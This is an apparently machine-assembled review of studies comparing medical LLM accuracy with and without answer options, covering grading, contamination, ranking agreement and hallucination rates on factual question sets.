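Large gaps appeared in tests of older models. *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0’s Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)* reports that GPT-4 did worse overall on licensing questions without answer options. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, which all date from 2024 or earlier. They built FreeMedQA, which pairs each free-response question with a multiple-choice version, and used a language model to grade the written answers. The models scored an average of 39.43 points lower without the options.

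People scored 22.29 points lower without the options, a somewhat larger drop than the gaps of 14 and 18 points between the two formats among the Leiden medical students. A gap of 20 points therefore doesn't show that a test-taker fails to understand medicine, because people also find it harder to recall an answer than to recognise one. The models in FreeMedQA lost about 17 points more than people.

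Singh and colleagues also hid more and more of the stem. When they hid all of it, the three models still beat chance by an average of 6.70 points from the options alone, and GPT-4o scored 37.34%. Their open answers were almost never right. The advantage from the options alone was much smaller than the 39-point gap, so most of that gap must come from guessing or from using the options together with the question.

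The largest recent comparison is by Nananukul and Kejriwal (November 2026). Their averages cover twelve models and 2,576 four-option questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 303 from MedBullets. They left out PubMedQA because a model that must answer yes, no or maybe faces the same choice whether or not the prompt lists the three words. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the tested models, graded each open-ended answer against the text of the correct option. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 23.9 percentage points.

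The best multiple-choice scores in that study were 94.7% on MedQA, above the expert level of 87.0%, and 83.8% on MedMCQA, below the expert level of 90.0%. Without options, the best model scored 76.5% on MedQA and 52.1% on MedMCQA. The expert figures come from the multiple-choice format, so they don't show whether a doctor would have done better on the open questions.

*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations, with and without answer options. Seven models received 1,035 cases piece by piece over several messages, with the question at the end. On average, they diagnosed 76.9% of cases correctly with options and 57.0% without. The paper mainly studies how models respond to misleading advice, but these scores come from baseline tests without it.

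Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, found much smaller gaps. They entered 162 questions from the professional medicine part of MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options, by hand into Perplexity, an AI search engine. Clinicians on the team graded the open answers. DeepSeek R1 scored 86.4% with options and 80.9% without them, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7% and 88.9%. Neither fall was statistically significant. With so few questions, the results are compatible with true gaps of up to about 11 points for R1 and 7 for Gemini, but not with gaps of 30.

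| Study | Models | Questions | Grader of open answers | Average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 3, from 2024 or earlier | Paired medical exam questions | Language model | | 39.4 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 12, from 2024 to 2026 | 2,576 from three exam sets | Claude Sonnet 5, with the key | 82.3% → 50.9% | 31.3 |
| Fang and colleagues | 7, mostly small or medical | 1,035 diagnostic cases | Text matching, then GPT-5-mini with the options | 76.9% → 57.0% | 19.9 |
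| Bajwa and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 162 from MMLU-Pro | Clinicians, with the key | 86.4% → 80.9% | 5.5 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | The same 162 | Clinicians, with the key | 90.7% → 88.9% | 1.8 |

### How much of the gap is guessing

The correction for guessing gives a first estimate for Nananukul and Kejriwal's result:

> K = (0.823 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.764

A model that knew 76.4% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would score 82.3%, so blind guessing explains about 6 of the 31 points lost when the options are removed. This assumes that the model guesses only when the options don't help it at all. If it guessed blindly on every question it couldn't answer in writing, its score would rise from 50.9% without options to 63.2% with them, so guessing would explain 12 points of the drop and leave 19 unexplained.

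The models did much better than blind guessers on the questions they couldn't answer in writing. Suppose that every question a model answers correctly without options is also one it answers correctly with them. Out of every 100 questions, the models failed 49.1 without options, and the options rescued 82.3 − 50.9 = 31.4 of these:

> 31.4 / 49.1 ≈ 64%

Random guessing would correctly answer 25% of the questions that a model missed when it had to write its own answers. With the options available, the model correctly answered at least 64% of them. The share would be higher if the model got any questions right in writing but wrong on the multiple-choice exam, because each one would have to be offset by another question that it got right only with the options to produce the same total scores.

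In Bajwa and colleagues' study, the models got some questions right only with the options and others only without them. Gemini chose the correct option on 11 of the 18 questions it had failed in writing, and R1 did so on 14 of 31, although a blind guess among ten options would be right only a tenth of the time. But Gemini also missed 8 questions on the multiple-choice exam that it answered correctly in writing, and R1 missed 5. Gemini's total therefore changed by only 3 questions, even though its result changed on 19 of the 162. This makes the exam a good guide to Gemini's overall accuracy here, but a poorer guide to which questions it can answer.

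The wrong answers in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study also suggest how the options helped. The judge accepted roughly 15,700 open answers, and 3,892 of them (about a quarter) matched the answer key exactly. It rejected roughly 15,200, and only 482 of those (3%) exactly matched a distractor. If the models had usually given one of the distractors, the second share should have been closer to the first. Most wrong answers were probably not among the options, like "ciprofloxacin" in the warfarin example, so seeing the options would have shown the model that its answer was wrong.

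### Whether the models had seen the questions before

All the exam sets that Nananukul and Kejriwal used are public, so the models may have seen the questions in training. To test for this contamination, the researchers gave each model only the four options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the model's question had the same meaning as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B on 9.3%.

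The models were more accurate on questions they could reconstruct:

| Average accuracy | Could reconstruct | Could not reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| With options | 88.4% | 81.0% |
| Without options | 62.9% | 48.4% |
| Format gap | 25.5 points | 32.6 points |

The format gap was smaller on familiar questions, meaning those a model could reconstruct, than on the rest. It should have been larger on them if memorised exam answers had caused it. The questions a model could not reconstruct made up between 73% and 91% of the total, so the familiar ones couldn't account for most of its score.

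A successful reconstruction is weak evidence of memory in any case, because a model can often infer a question from its options. Two runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, each reviewed 120 accepted reconstructions. Both judged that 107 of them could have come from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail that only memory could have supplied. (The prompt had told the models to keep the question short and not invent patient details, which would have hidden some traces of memory.)

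The judge itself seems to have been accurate. It accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 deliberately mismatched pairs.

In another check, the models received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to complete it. If they had memorised the text, naming the question set and asking for the exact wording should have helped. The average overlap with the original barely changed, at 22.4 on a 100-point scale with the name and 22.3 without. Near-verbatim completions were rare, with 10 out of 2,160 when the set was named and 4 when it was not.

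Nananukul and Kejriwal nevertheless conclude that familiarity contributes a little to the scores, but one of their own analyses gives reason to doubt this. When they compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly. Some questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct. None of these tests can prove that the models had not seen the questions, since most developers don't publish their training data.

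A result from outside medicine shows that scores can fall considerably without answer options even when the questions have not been memorised. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six chatbots, with and without options, on questions from 6 April 2026 about current news, which are very unlikely to have been in their training data. The chatbots got 86.9% right with options and about 71% without.

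### How the choice of questions changes the gap

Nananukul and Kejriwal used every question in their samples, whereas the *KMed-31B Technical Report* screened out those that depend on their options. Without the options, average accuracy fell by 28.7 points on MedQA, 28.4 on MedBullets and 35.6 on MedMCQA (from 76.3% to 40.7%).

Many MedMCQA questions are too short or badly worded to make sense without their options. The reviewers for *Medmarks* found one that reads "Blockers are indicated in", with the options phobia, schizophrenia, anxiety and mania, and assumed that the writer meant beta-blockers. A model that sees only the question might reasonably answer "high blood pressure", a common reason for prescribing beta-blockers, and get no credit. Another is about the concentration of tropicamide, a drug in eye drops, and has four numbers as options. The reviewers couldn't tell what it meant,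 since the drug can come in any concentration.

If a tenth of the questions were impossible to answer without the options, and the models scored their usual 82.3% on them with the options, those questions alone would add about 8 points to the gap between the two formats. The real share in Nananukul and Kejriwal's sample is unknown, but some invalid questions got past even the filters in the Polish exam study.

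Fang and colleagues' cases all ask for a diagnosis, so the type of answer needed is clear even without the options. On their 174 diagnosis questions from MedMCQA, accuracy fell by an average of 14.1 points when the options were removed, the smallest drop among their five sets. GPT-OSS-20B, which both studies tested, had an open-answer accuracy of 34.5% on Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedMCQA sample and 70.5% on Fang and colleagues'. Its drop was 34.3 points in the first study and 23.1 in the second. The studies also graded answers differently, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole difference.

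The gap can still be large when a test covers only diagnosis. On 100 dermatology cases from public educational material, the same seven models fell 35.4 points, from 79.7% to 44.3%. Qwen3-4B lost 54 points on these cases and 16.6 on MedQA. Since the models and the grading method were the same for all five sets, the cases must account for most of this difference. A list of four skin conditions may help a model more because it rules out many similar-looking diseases, though Fang and colleagues did not test this.

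### How strict grading changes the gap

Fang and colleagues scored the same open answers in two ways, so any difference between the scores comes from grading. A program that compared the wording of each answer with the options marked an average of 35.0% correct. When GPT-5-mini also judged the answers that the program could not resolve, the average rose to 57.0%. The format gap is 20 points with GPT-5-mini's judgments included, but would have been about 42 with the program alone, which is larger than the gap in FreeMedQA.

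The more lenient score is probably too high. The judge, GPT-5-mini, saw the case's original options without knowing which was correct, and chose the one that described the same disease as the model's answer. Two resident physicians did the same for 70 answers without seeing the judge's choices. They agreed with the judge in 80.7% of their ratings and with each other on 84.6% of answers.

The judge erred mostly by accepting too many answers. The physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it accepted, but they found a valid match in just 1 of 68 ratings of answers it rejected. Most of the unconfirmed matches were related diagnoses, such as an associated condition. If the judge made errors at these rates throughout the study, open-answer accuracy would be about 50% and the gap about 27 points. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it would put the result much closer to Nananukul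 and Kejriwal's.

Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a licensed veterinarian to review 50 of their judge's verdicts on open answers. The veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections and 24 of the 25 acceptances, and called the other acceptance borderline because the model had written "DNA damage" where the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. The veterinarian could see each verdict and the judge's reason for it, which makes agreement more likely than in the blind review by Fang's physicians. Because the sample of rejections was small, as many as about 11% of all the judge's rejections could still be wrong. At that rate, the true open-answer accuracy would be 5 or 6 points higher, so wrongly rejected answers can explain only a small part of the 31-point gap.

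That review mainly tested whether answers matched the key. A medically sound answer that differs from the key still counts as wrong, and the JMIRx Med study by Bajwa and colleagues suggests this can be common. They considered 17 of Gemini's 18 open answers marked wrong clinically reasonable. Accepting those 17 would have raised Gemini's score without options to 161 out of 162, higher than its score with options. In most cases only one clinician graded the answer, and all the graders were study authors, so a blind panel might have accepted fewer.

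Some of the answer keys are probably wrong too. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the 107 questions that all twelve models missed on the exam, including those from PubMedQA. It flagged 65 of the keys as wrong, outdated or open to another answer, and a second reviewer assigned to defend the keys did not reject these flags. No clinician has checked them. Removing all the flagged questions, including 60 on which the leading models disagreed, raised every model's exam accuracy by two to three points. A wrong key lowers scores both with and without options, so it affects the gap between them less than a question with several good answers does.

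### Whether stronger models lose less

Stronger models tend to lose fewer points when the options are removed. *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (2024) found that small models' scores fell the most on an open version of MedQA, while DeepSeek-R1's fell only modestly. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six companies. The larger models led by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, so their scores fell by about 3 points less.

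Multiple-choice exam scores make small models look closer to the best ones than they are, which matters to hospitals that want to run a small model on their own computers to keep patient data in-house. When the options are removed, the larger models' lead grows in percentage points but not in odds of success, which allow for exam scores being near their ceiling.

A weak model can also have a small gap because its score has less room to fall. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, had the lowest exam score in Fang and colleagues' study. It got about 58% with options and 46.5% without, and its gap of about 12 points was the smallest of the seven models.

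DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, lost 5.5 points in Bajwa and colleagues' study, while the company's much newer V4 Pro lost 28.9 in Nananukul and Kejriwal's, so model strength can't explain why Bajwa and colleagues' gaps were so small. Several differences in the test may have narrowed R1's gap. R1 ran inside a search engine and cited sources, so it could probably look things up. The prompt also asked for a diagnosis and alternatives, which gave the clinicians more text in which to find the right answer. And the ten options left less room for lucky guesses on the exam. Bajwa and colleagues did not vary these conditions separately, so it isn't clear from their data which mattered most.

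### How much the models wrote before answering

Removing the options may also change how long a model reasons before it answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that only the options differed between their two tests. But in their usage records, the average request took about 2,200 *tokens* (the word fragments in which models process text) with options and about 700 without, counting both the prompt and the reply. That drop is much larger than the missing options can explain.

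The last column of this table shows each model's tokens per question without options as a share of its tokens per question with them.

| Model | With options | Without options | Format gap | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 48% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 24% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 75% |
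| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 | 31% |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 31.3 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 23% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 11% |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 11% |

The three models with the largest gaps also had the largest drops in token use, to about a tenth of what they used with options. MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per open question, including the question itself, so it can't have written much more than its answer. Among the other nine models, token use and the gap show no clear relation. The drops in token use are approximate because the counts with options include the PubMedQA questions, which come with an abstract to read.

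Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that the two MedGemma models' scores fell the most because medical training makes models rely more on the options. But in Fang and colleagues' study, the two MedGemma models had the smallest gaps of the seven models tested. The two studies' instructions also had opposite effects on reasoning. Fang and colleagues let the models briefly explain their reasoning before answering when there were no options, but required a short structured reply with no explanation when there were.

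MedGemma 27B appears in both studies, and its MedQA results were very different:

| Study | With options | Without options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 92.0% | 56.1% | 35.9 |
| Fang and colleagues | 75.3% | 64.2% | 11.1 |

About two-thirds of the difference between these gaps comes from the lower exam score in the second study, and a third from better open answers. A small gap can therefore result from a poor exam score. GPT-OSS-20B, which can reason before its visible reply, had similar MedQA gaps in the two studies, at 23.3 and 27.5 points. This is consistent with the rules about explanations having affected MedGemma more, though the studies also used different MedQA questions and judges.

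Reasoning is unlikely to account for most of the gap in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study. Qwen 3.5 9B used its built-in reasoning mode on the exam, and turning this off lowered its score by only about 3 points. The larger Qwen 3.5 35B took the exam with that mode off and still had a gap of 30.1 points. None of the four studies gave each model the same opportunity to reason in both formats on questions that make sense without their options, which would be needed to measure the effect properly.

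## Whether multiple choice still ranks models correctly

A hospital choosing between two models may not care that both score 30 points lower without answer options, as long as the better one ranks first on the multiple-choice exam. This is the strongest argument for keeping multiple-choice scores. Chandak and colleagues favour open answers but accept part of this argument. They agree that the order of the models matters more than their exact accuracy, because people use public leaderboards to decide which model to use.

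### When inflated scores keep the right order

The order stays the same if the options add the same number of points to every score. It also stays the same if they rescue the same share of each model's failures. Let A be a model's accuracy without options, and let g be the share of its failed questions that it gets right once it sees the options. If it also keeps every question it answered correctly in writing, its exam score S is

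> S = A + g(1 − A)

For two models with the same g,

> S₁ − S₂ = (1 − g)(A₁ − A₂)

If two models have the same g, the better one still scores higher on the multiple-choice exam, but its lead shrinks. With a g of 64%, the average in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, a 10-point lead in open answers becomes a 3.6-point lead on the exam. Blind guessing among m options gives every model a g of 1/m, so on average it can't change the order.

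The order can change when g differs between models. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly in writing and gets half of the rest right when given the options. Another answers 55% correctly in writing and gets 60% of the rest right with the options. The first scores 80% on the multiple-choice exam and the second 82%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

This happened in Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, where MedGemma 4B led GPT-OSS 20B by 1.4 points with options and trailed it by 11.1 points without them. By the formula above, the options turned 65% of MedGemma's failures into correct answers, compared with 55% of GPT-OSS's. Across the twelve models, this share ranged from 47% to 74%.

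### Measuring how well two rankings agree

*Spearman's rank correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures the agreement between two rankings. For n models with no ties, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and

> ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. These are the MedQA results of the seven models that Fang and colleagues tested in both formats:

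| Model | With options | Rank | Without options | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 1 | 75.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 2 | 58.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Med42-70B | 78.7% | 3 | 56.4% | 4 | 1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 75.3% | 4 | 64.2% | 2 | 4 |
| Med42-8B | 66.5% | 5 | 48.8% | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.8% | 6 | 43.2% | 7 | 1 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.1% | 7 | 44.6% | 6 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so

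> ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.86

Despite that high correlation, the ranking changed in a way that could matter to a buyer. MedGemma-27B moved from fourth place on the exam to second on the open answers, overtaking GPT-OSS-20B, which had led it by 10.5 points. A hospital limited to models it can run on its own computers would have picked GPT-OSS-20B based on the exam scores but MedGemma-27B based on the open answers.

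On Fang and colleagues' other four sets of cases, ρ is between 0.75 and 0.88. GPT-5-mini came first in both formats on all five sets. On the MedMCQA cases, GPT-OSS-20B fell from second place to fifth.

For Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models, ρ is 0.91, and the top four were the same in both formats. But without the options, MedGemma 27B fell from fifth place to eighth, and GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh. These two models also switched order in the other study, in the opposite direction. The studies had different rules about written reasoning, so a ranking by open answers can also depend on how the researchers run the test.

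### Rankings that changed

Chandak and colleagues compared the two formats for 17 models. On the MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without options, Gemma 3 27B and R1-Distill Llama 70B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, fell considerably in the ranking. On GPQA-Diamond, Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell. All four are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models that rose were GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are all commercial.

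The researchers suggest that companies tune their commercial models for chat, where questions come without answer options, while some developers of open models focus more on benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training one model both ways. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the three commercial models that rose are their companies' smaller, cheaper ones.

Three matchers used to grade answers produced slightly different rankings, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The choice of questions mattered more. When the team used all of MMLU-Pro, including questions that can't be answered without the options, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also dropped considerably.

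Chandak and colleagues argue that such questions may not affect a ranking because they only add noise. The two extra falls give some reason to doubt this. A model that is better at guessing the intent behind a vague question will gain on the others. The results from the filtered questions are therefore better evidence, although GPQA-Diamond had only 126 of them, so each is worth 0.8 points.

The two formats can agree much less on how models rank when the questions are about images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.67 on one set of general image questions, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on a third. At 0.09, the formats agree on the better model in about 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with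 18 of 21 pairs (86%) in Fang and colleagues' MedQA results.

### Rankings that held

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (May 2026) provides the clearest evidence for stable rankings. It tested six chatbots with web search on 150 questions about one day's BBC reporting, both with and without answer options. Gemini 3 Pro had complete results for only 100 questions, so there were 850 pairs of answers in total. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points without the options, but the ranking stayed the same regardless of which of the three model judges graded the answers.

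The matching order is unlikely to be luck, since six models can be ranked in 720 ways. But these models were easy to tell apart. In the study's main two-week test, which was all multiple-choice, they scored from 69.0% (GPT-4o mini) to 95.6% (Gemini 3 Flash). The weakest model also lost the most when the options were removed, dropping 22 points, compared with 11 for Gemini 3 Pro and 13 for Grok 4. The options had therefore narrowed the gaps between models without changing their order.

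Gemini 3 Pro's rank is less certain than the others' because its missing results included all the Hindi questions, and Hindi was every chatbot's worst language in the main test. The study also covered only news, where most errors came from failing to find the right source, so its result may not apply to medical questions that a model answers from memory. Six models are also too few to show how often models with similar scores switch ranks.

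A larger comparison in medicine also found fairly stable rankings. In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked models about patients' hospital discharge summaries. For 200 randomly chosen patients, 23 models answered the questions both with and without options, and GPT-5.4 graded the open answers against a reference. The rank correlation between the two formats was 0.88 for questions about the content of the records and 0.89 for questions about which part of the records supported an answer.

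These models also differed widely in multiple-choice accuracy, from 43.3% to 97.9% on the full set of content questions. With 23 models, even a ρ of 0.88 corresponds to a typical change of about three places in rank. The models were also given the records, so the answer options provided less extra help than they would on an exam that tests recall.

### Whether the same models lead across Medmarks

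*Medmarks*, a test suite for medical models, includes 19 benchmarks that a program can score, most of them multiple-choice. It also includes open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions and writing clinical notes. Models acting as judges grade these. The suite ranks models by *win rate*, which is how often a model beats another on the same benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks with slightly more weight for the larger ones.

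Twelve models have results for both parts:

| Model | Rank on program-scored tasks | Rank on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 235B | 7 | 3 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 9 | 11 |
| Baichuan M2 32B | 10 | 7 |
| gpt-oss 20b | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12 | 12 |

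The rank correlation between the mostly multiple-choice part and the open-ended part is 0.55, or 0.71 without Gemini 3 Pro. This is well below the correlations for medical questions that models answered in both formats. The model that ranks first on the mostly multiple-choice part ranks eighth on the open-ended part.

These results don't settle whether removing the answer options changes how models rank, because most of the open-ended tasks aren't the same questions with the options removed. A model can answer medical questions correctly and still write poor clinical notes. The win rates also come from comparisons among different sets of models, with 71 configurations in the first part and these twelve in the second.

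The judges may also have influenced the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini graded most of the open-ended tasks, and OpenAI models took first, second and fourth place. But a second judge from Google or xAI shared most of the grading, and Gemini 3 Pro came eighth even though a Google judge helped grade many of the tasks.

The suite also includes a preliminary test of models as *agents*, which choose their own steps and use tools. The models had to find information in electronic patient records and place orders. GLM 4.7 narrowly beat GPT-5.1 and clearly beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both had ranked above it on the program-scored tasks. Qwen3 30B clearly beat the much larger Qwen3 235B. In 51 of the 70 cases that only the smaller Qwen model solved, the larger one referred to the wrong patient, a mistake that exam questions would not reveal.

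This agent test had only 300 cases, and the software did not pass GPT-5.1's earlier reasoning back to it between steps, which may have lowered its score. A better test could easily rank the models differently. For now, *Medmarks* gives a buyer little reason to assume that the model that does best on medical exams will also do best on other medical work.

### Which exam rankings to trust

A ranking should hold when the models' scores are far apart and their developers trained them in similar ways, because the answer options then help them about equally. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the larger of each company's two models scored higher in both formats in all six cases. This was true even of DeepSeek's models, which were only 0.3 points apart on the exam.

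Comparing small and large models from different developers is riskier. Answer options tend to narrow the gap between them, so a small model that scores slightly higher on a multiple-choice exam may do much worse on open-ended questions, as MedGemma 4B did.

Training aimed at exams can also distort a ranking. *Medmarks* comes with training sets, and in a demonstration its developers rewarded a small model for picking the right option on MedMCQA, among other things. Such training may teach a model some medicine, but it can also teach it to use the options, which would raise g more than A.

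Medical training doesn't always have this effect. Baichuan M3, a medical version of Qwen3 235B, had a slightly lower win rate than the original on the program-scored tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but a higher one on the open-ended tasks (0.568 against 0.516). A buyer would need to know what the training rewarded, which isn't clear from the label "medical model".

Multiple choice ranks models least reliably when their scores are close. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested a format in which several questions share one pool of answers, which makes it harder to find the right answer by elimination. On a reading-comprehension set, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points under ordinary multiple choice, but it lost about 5 points more than Gemma in the new format and fell behind. Overall rankings on text questions were still similar in the two formats, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

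Even the order of the options can change a model's score by more than a small lead over another model. On a set of 100 difficult medical questions in *Medmarks*, Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 points apart when the researchers shuffled the options between runs, but only 2 points apart when they kept the order fixed. *Check The Scoreboard* suggests breaking ties between models with similar scores by using other scoring schemes, such as elimination scoring. That would rank those models by a different skill, which may not be the ability to write a correct answer.

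Multiple-choice scores leave little room for differences between models near the top of the scale. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's multiple-choice test, GPT-5.6 Luna led Qwen 3.7 Plus by 0.2 points, or about five questions out of 2,576. Without options, it led by 5.2 points, or about 134 questions. The multiple-choice test put the two models in the right order, but a buyer would reasonably have treated them as equal from that result alone. If a second model matched Darwin's perfect score on MedQA, the exam could not rank the two.

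## Whether high scorers write accurate answers and admit ignorance

An exam score, even a perfect one, also leaves open what else a model writes when it gives the right answer. Suppose a doctor describes the warfarin patient to a chatbot, without listing any antibiotics, and gets this invented reply:

> The most likely cause is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which slows the liver's breakdown of warfarin. Fosfomycin has the same effect. The warfarin dose can stay as it is. In a 2019 trial by Hartwell and colleagues, the INR returned to normal within two days.

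The first sentence gives the correct answer, so answer matching would accept the whole reply. But fosfomycin barely affects warfarin, a patient with an INR of 6.1 would normally skip a dose or two, and the trial doesn't exist. The reply also doesn't mention that the doctor should look for signs of bleeding and repeat the INR test.

Invented references were common in early chatbots. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) checked 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 had made up 18%. Omissions can become more common even as a model improves overall. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than the previous version on the testing firm's general index but 14 points lower on a set of questions about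 software, because it left out key facts more often.

A multiple-choice exam also can't show whether a model would have admitted that it didn't know. The simplest tests of this use short questions that the model is allowed to decline to answer.

### Short questions that a model may decline

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions that each have one short, checkable answer. A model judge compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper reports that GPT-4o and Claude both got fewer than half of the questions right. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the same questions right.

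OpenAI's researchers kept the answers short because long replies, which can contain dozens of factual claims, are much harder to grade. They left open whether a model that becomes more accurate on short answers also becomes more accurate on long ones.

Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, and certain topics were overrepresented. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) therefore filtered and corrected the set, leaving 1,000 questions, and improved the judge's instructions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test, FACTS Parametric, on facts that many users have shown interest in. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which developers usually include in training data, so a model that answers wrongly has probably seen the fact but failed to recall it. Models take both tests without web search.

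The test with the most current results is AA-Omniscience, also from Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to draw 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in six fields, including health, law and science. The system also rewrote or removed ambiguous questions, and the team tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The model being tested has no tools and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

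A judge with the reference answer then sorts each reply into one of four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The judge marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the judge marks the question as not attempted.

The current version of the test, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Publication doesn't seem to have distorted the scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's results page, reports an average difference of only 0.2 points between public and private questions across 86 models.

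### What the hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis reports how often a model is right, but also what it does with the other questions. Its *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly:

> hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Suppose models U and V each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and give no partly correct answers, but U has a hallucination rate of 59% and V has a rate of 4%.

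| | Model U | Model V |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% |
| False answers (rate × 40) | about 24 | about 2 |
| Abstentions | about 16 | about 38 |
| Precision (correct answers as a share of answers given) | about 72% | about 97% |

If both guessed blindly on the rest of a four-option exam, each would score about 70%. A user who can't check the answers would be much better off with V.

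The two rates in the example are real. Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates in autumn 2026 at the highest effort settings tested. It found a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that on the older question set, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current set, it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the successor scored 5 points higher on the firm's general index.

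### Counting the false answers

The hallucination rate leaves out how many questions a model gets right, so it can't be used alone to compare the number of false answers. If A is the share of questions answered correctly and H is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that get a false answer is H(1 − A). The test's *net score* subtracts these false answers from the correct ones:

> net score = 100 × (A − H(1 − A))

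A model that is always right scores 100, one that abstains on every question scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −100. With this formula, any two of the published figures (net score, hallucination rate and percentage correct) determine the third. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, so it must have answered about 65% of the questions correctly.

| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | False, per 100 questions | Net score |
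|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 69% | 22 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50% | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | 5 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | 2 | 46 |

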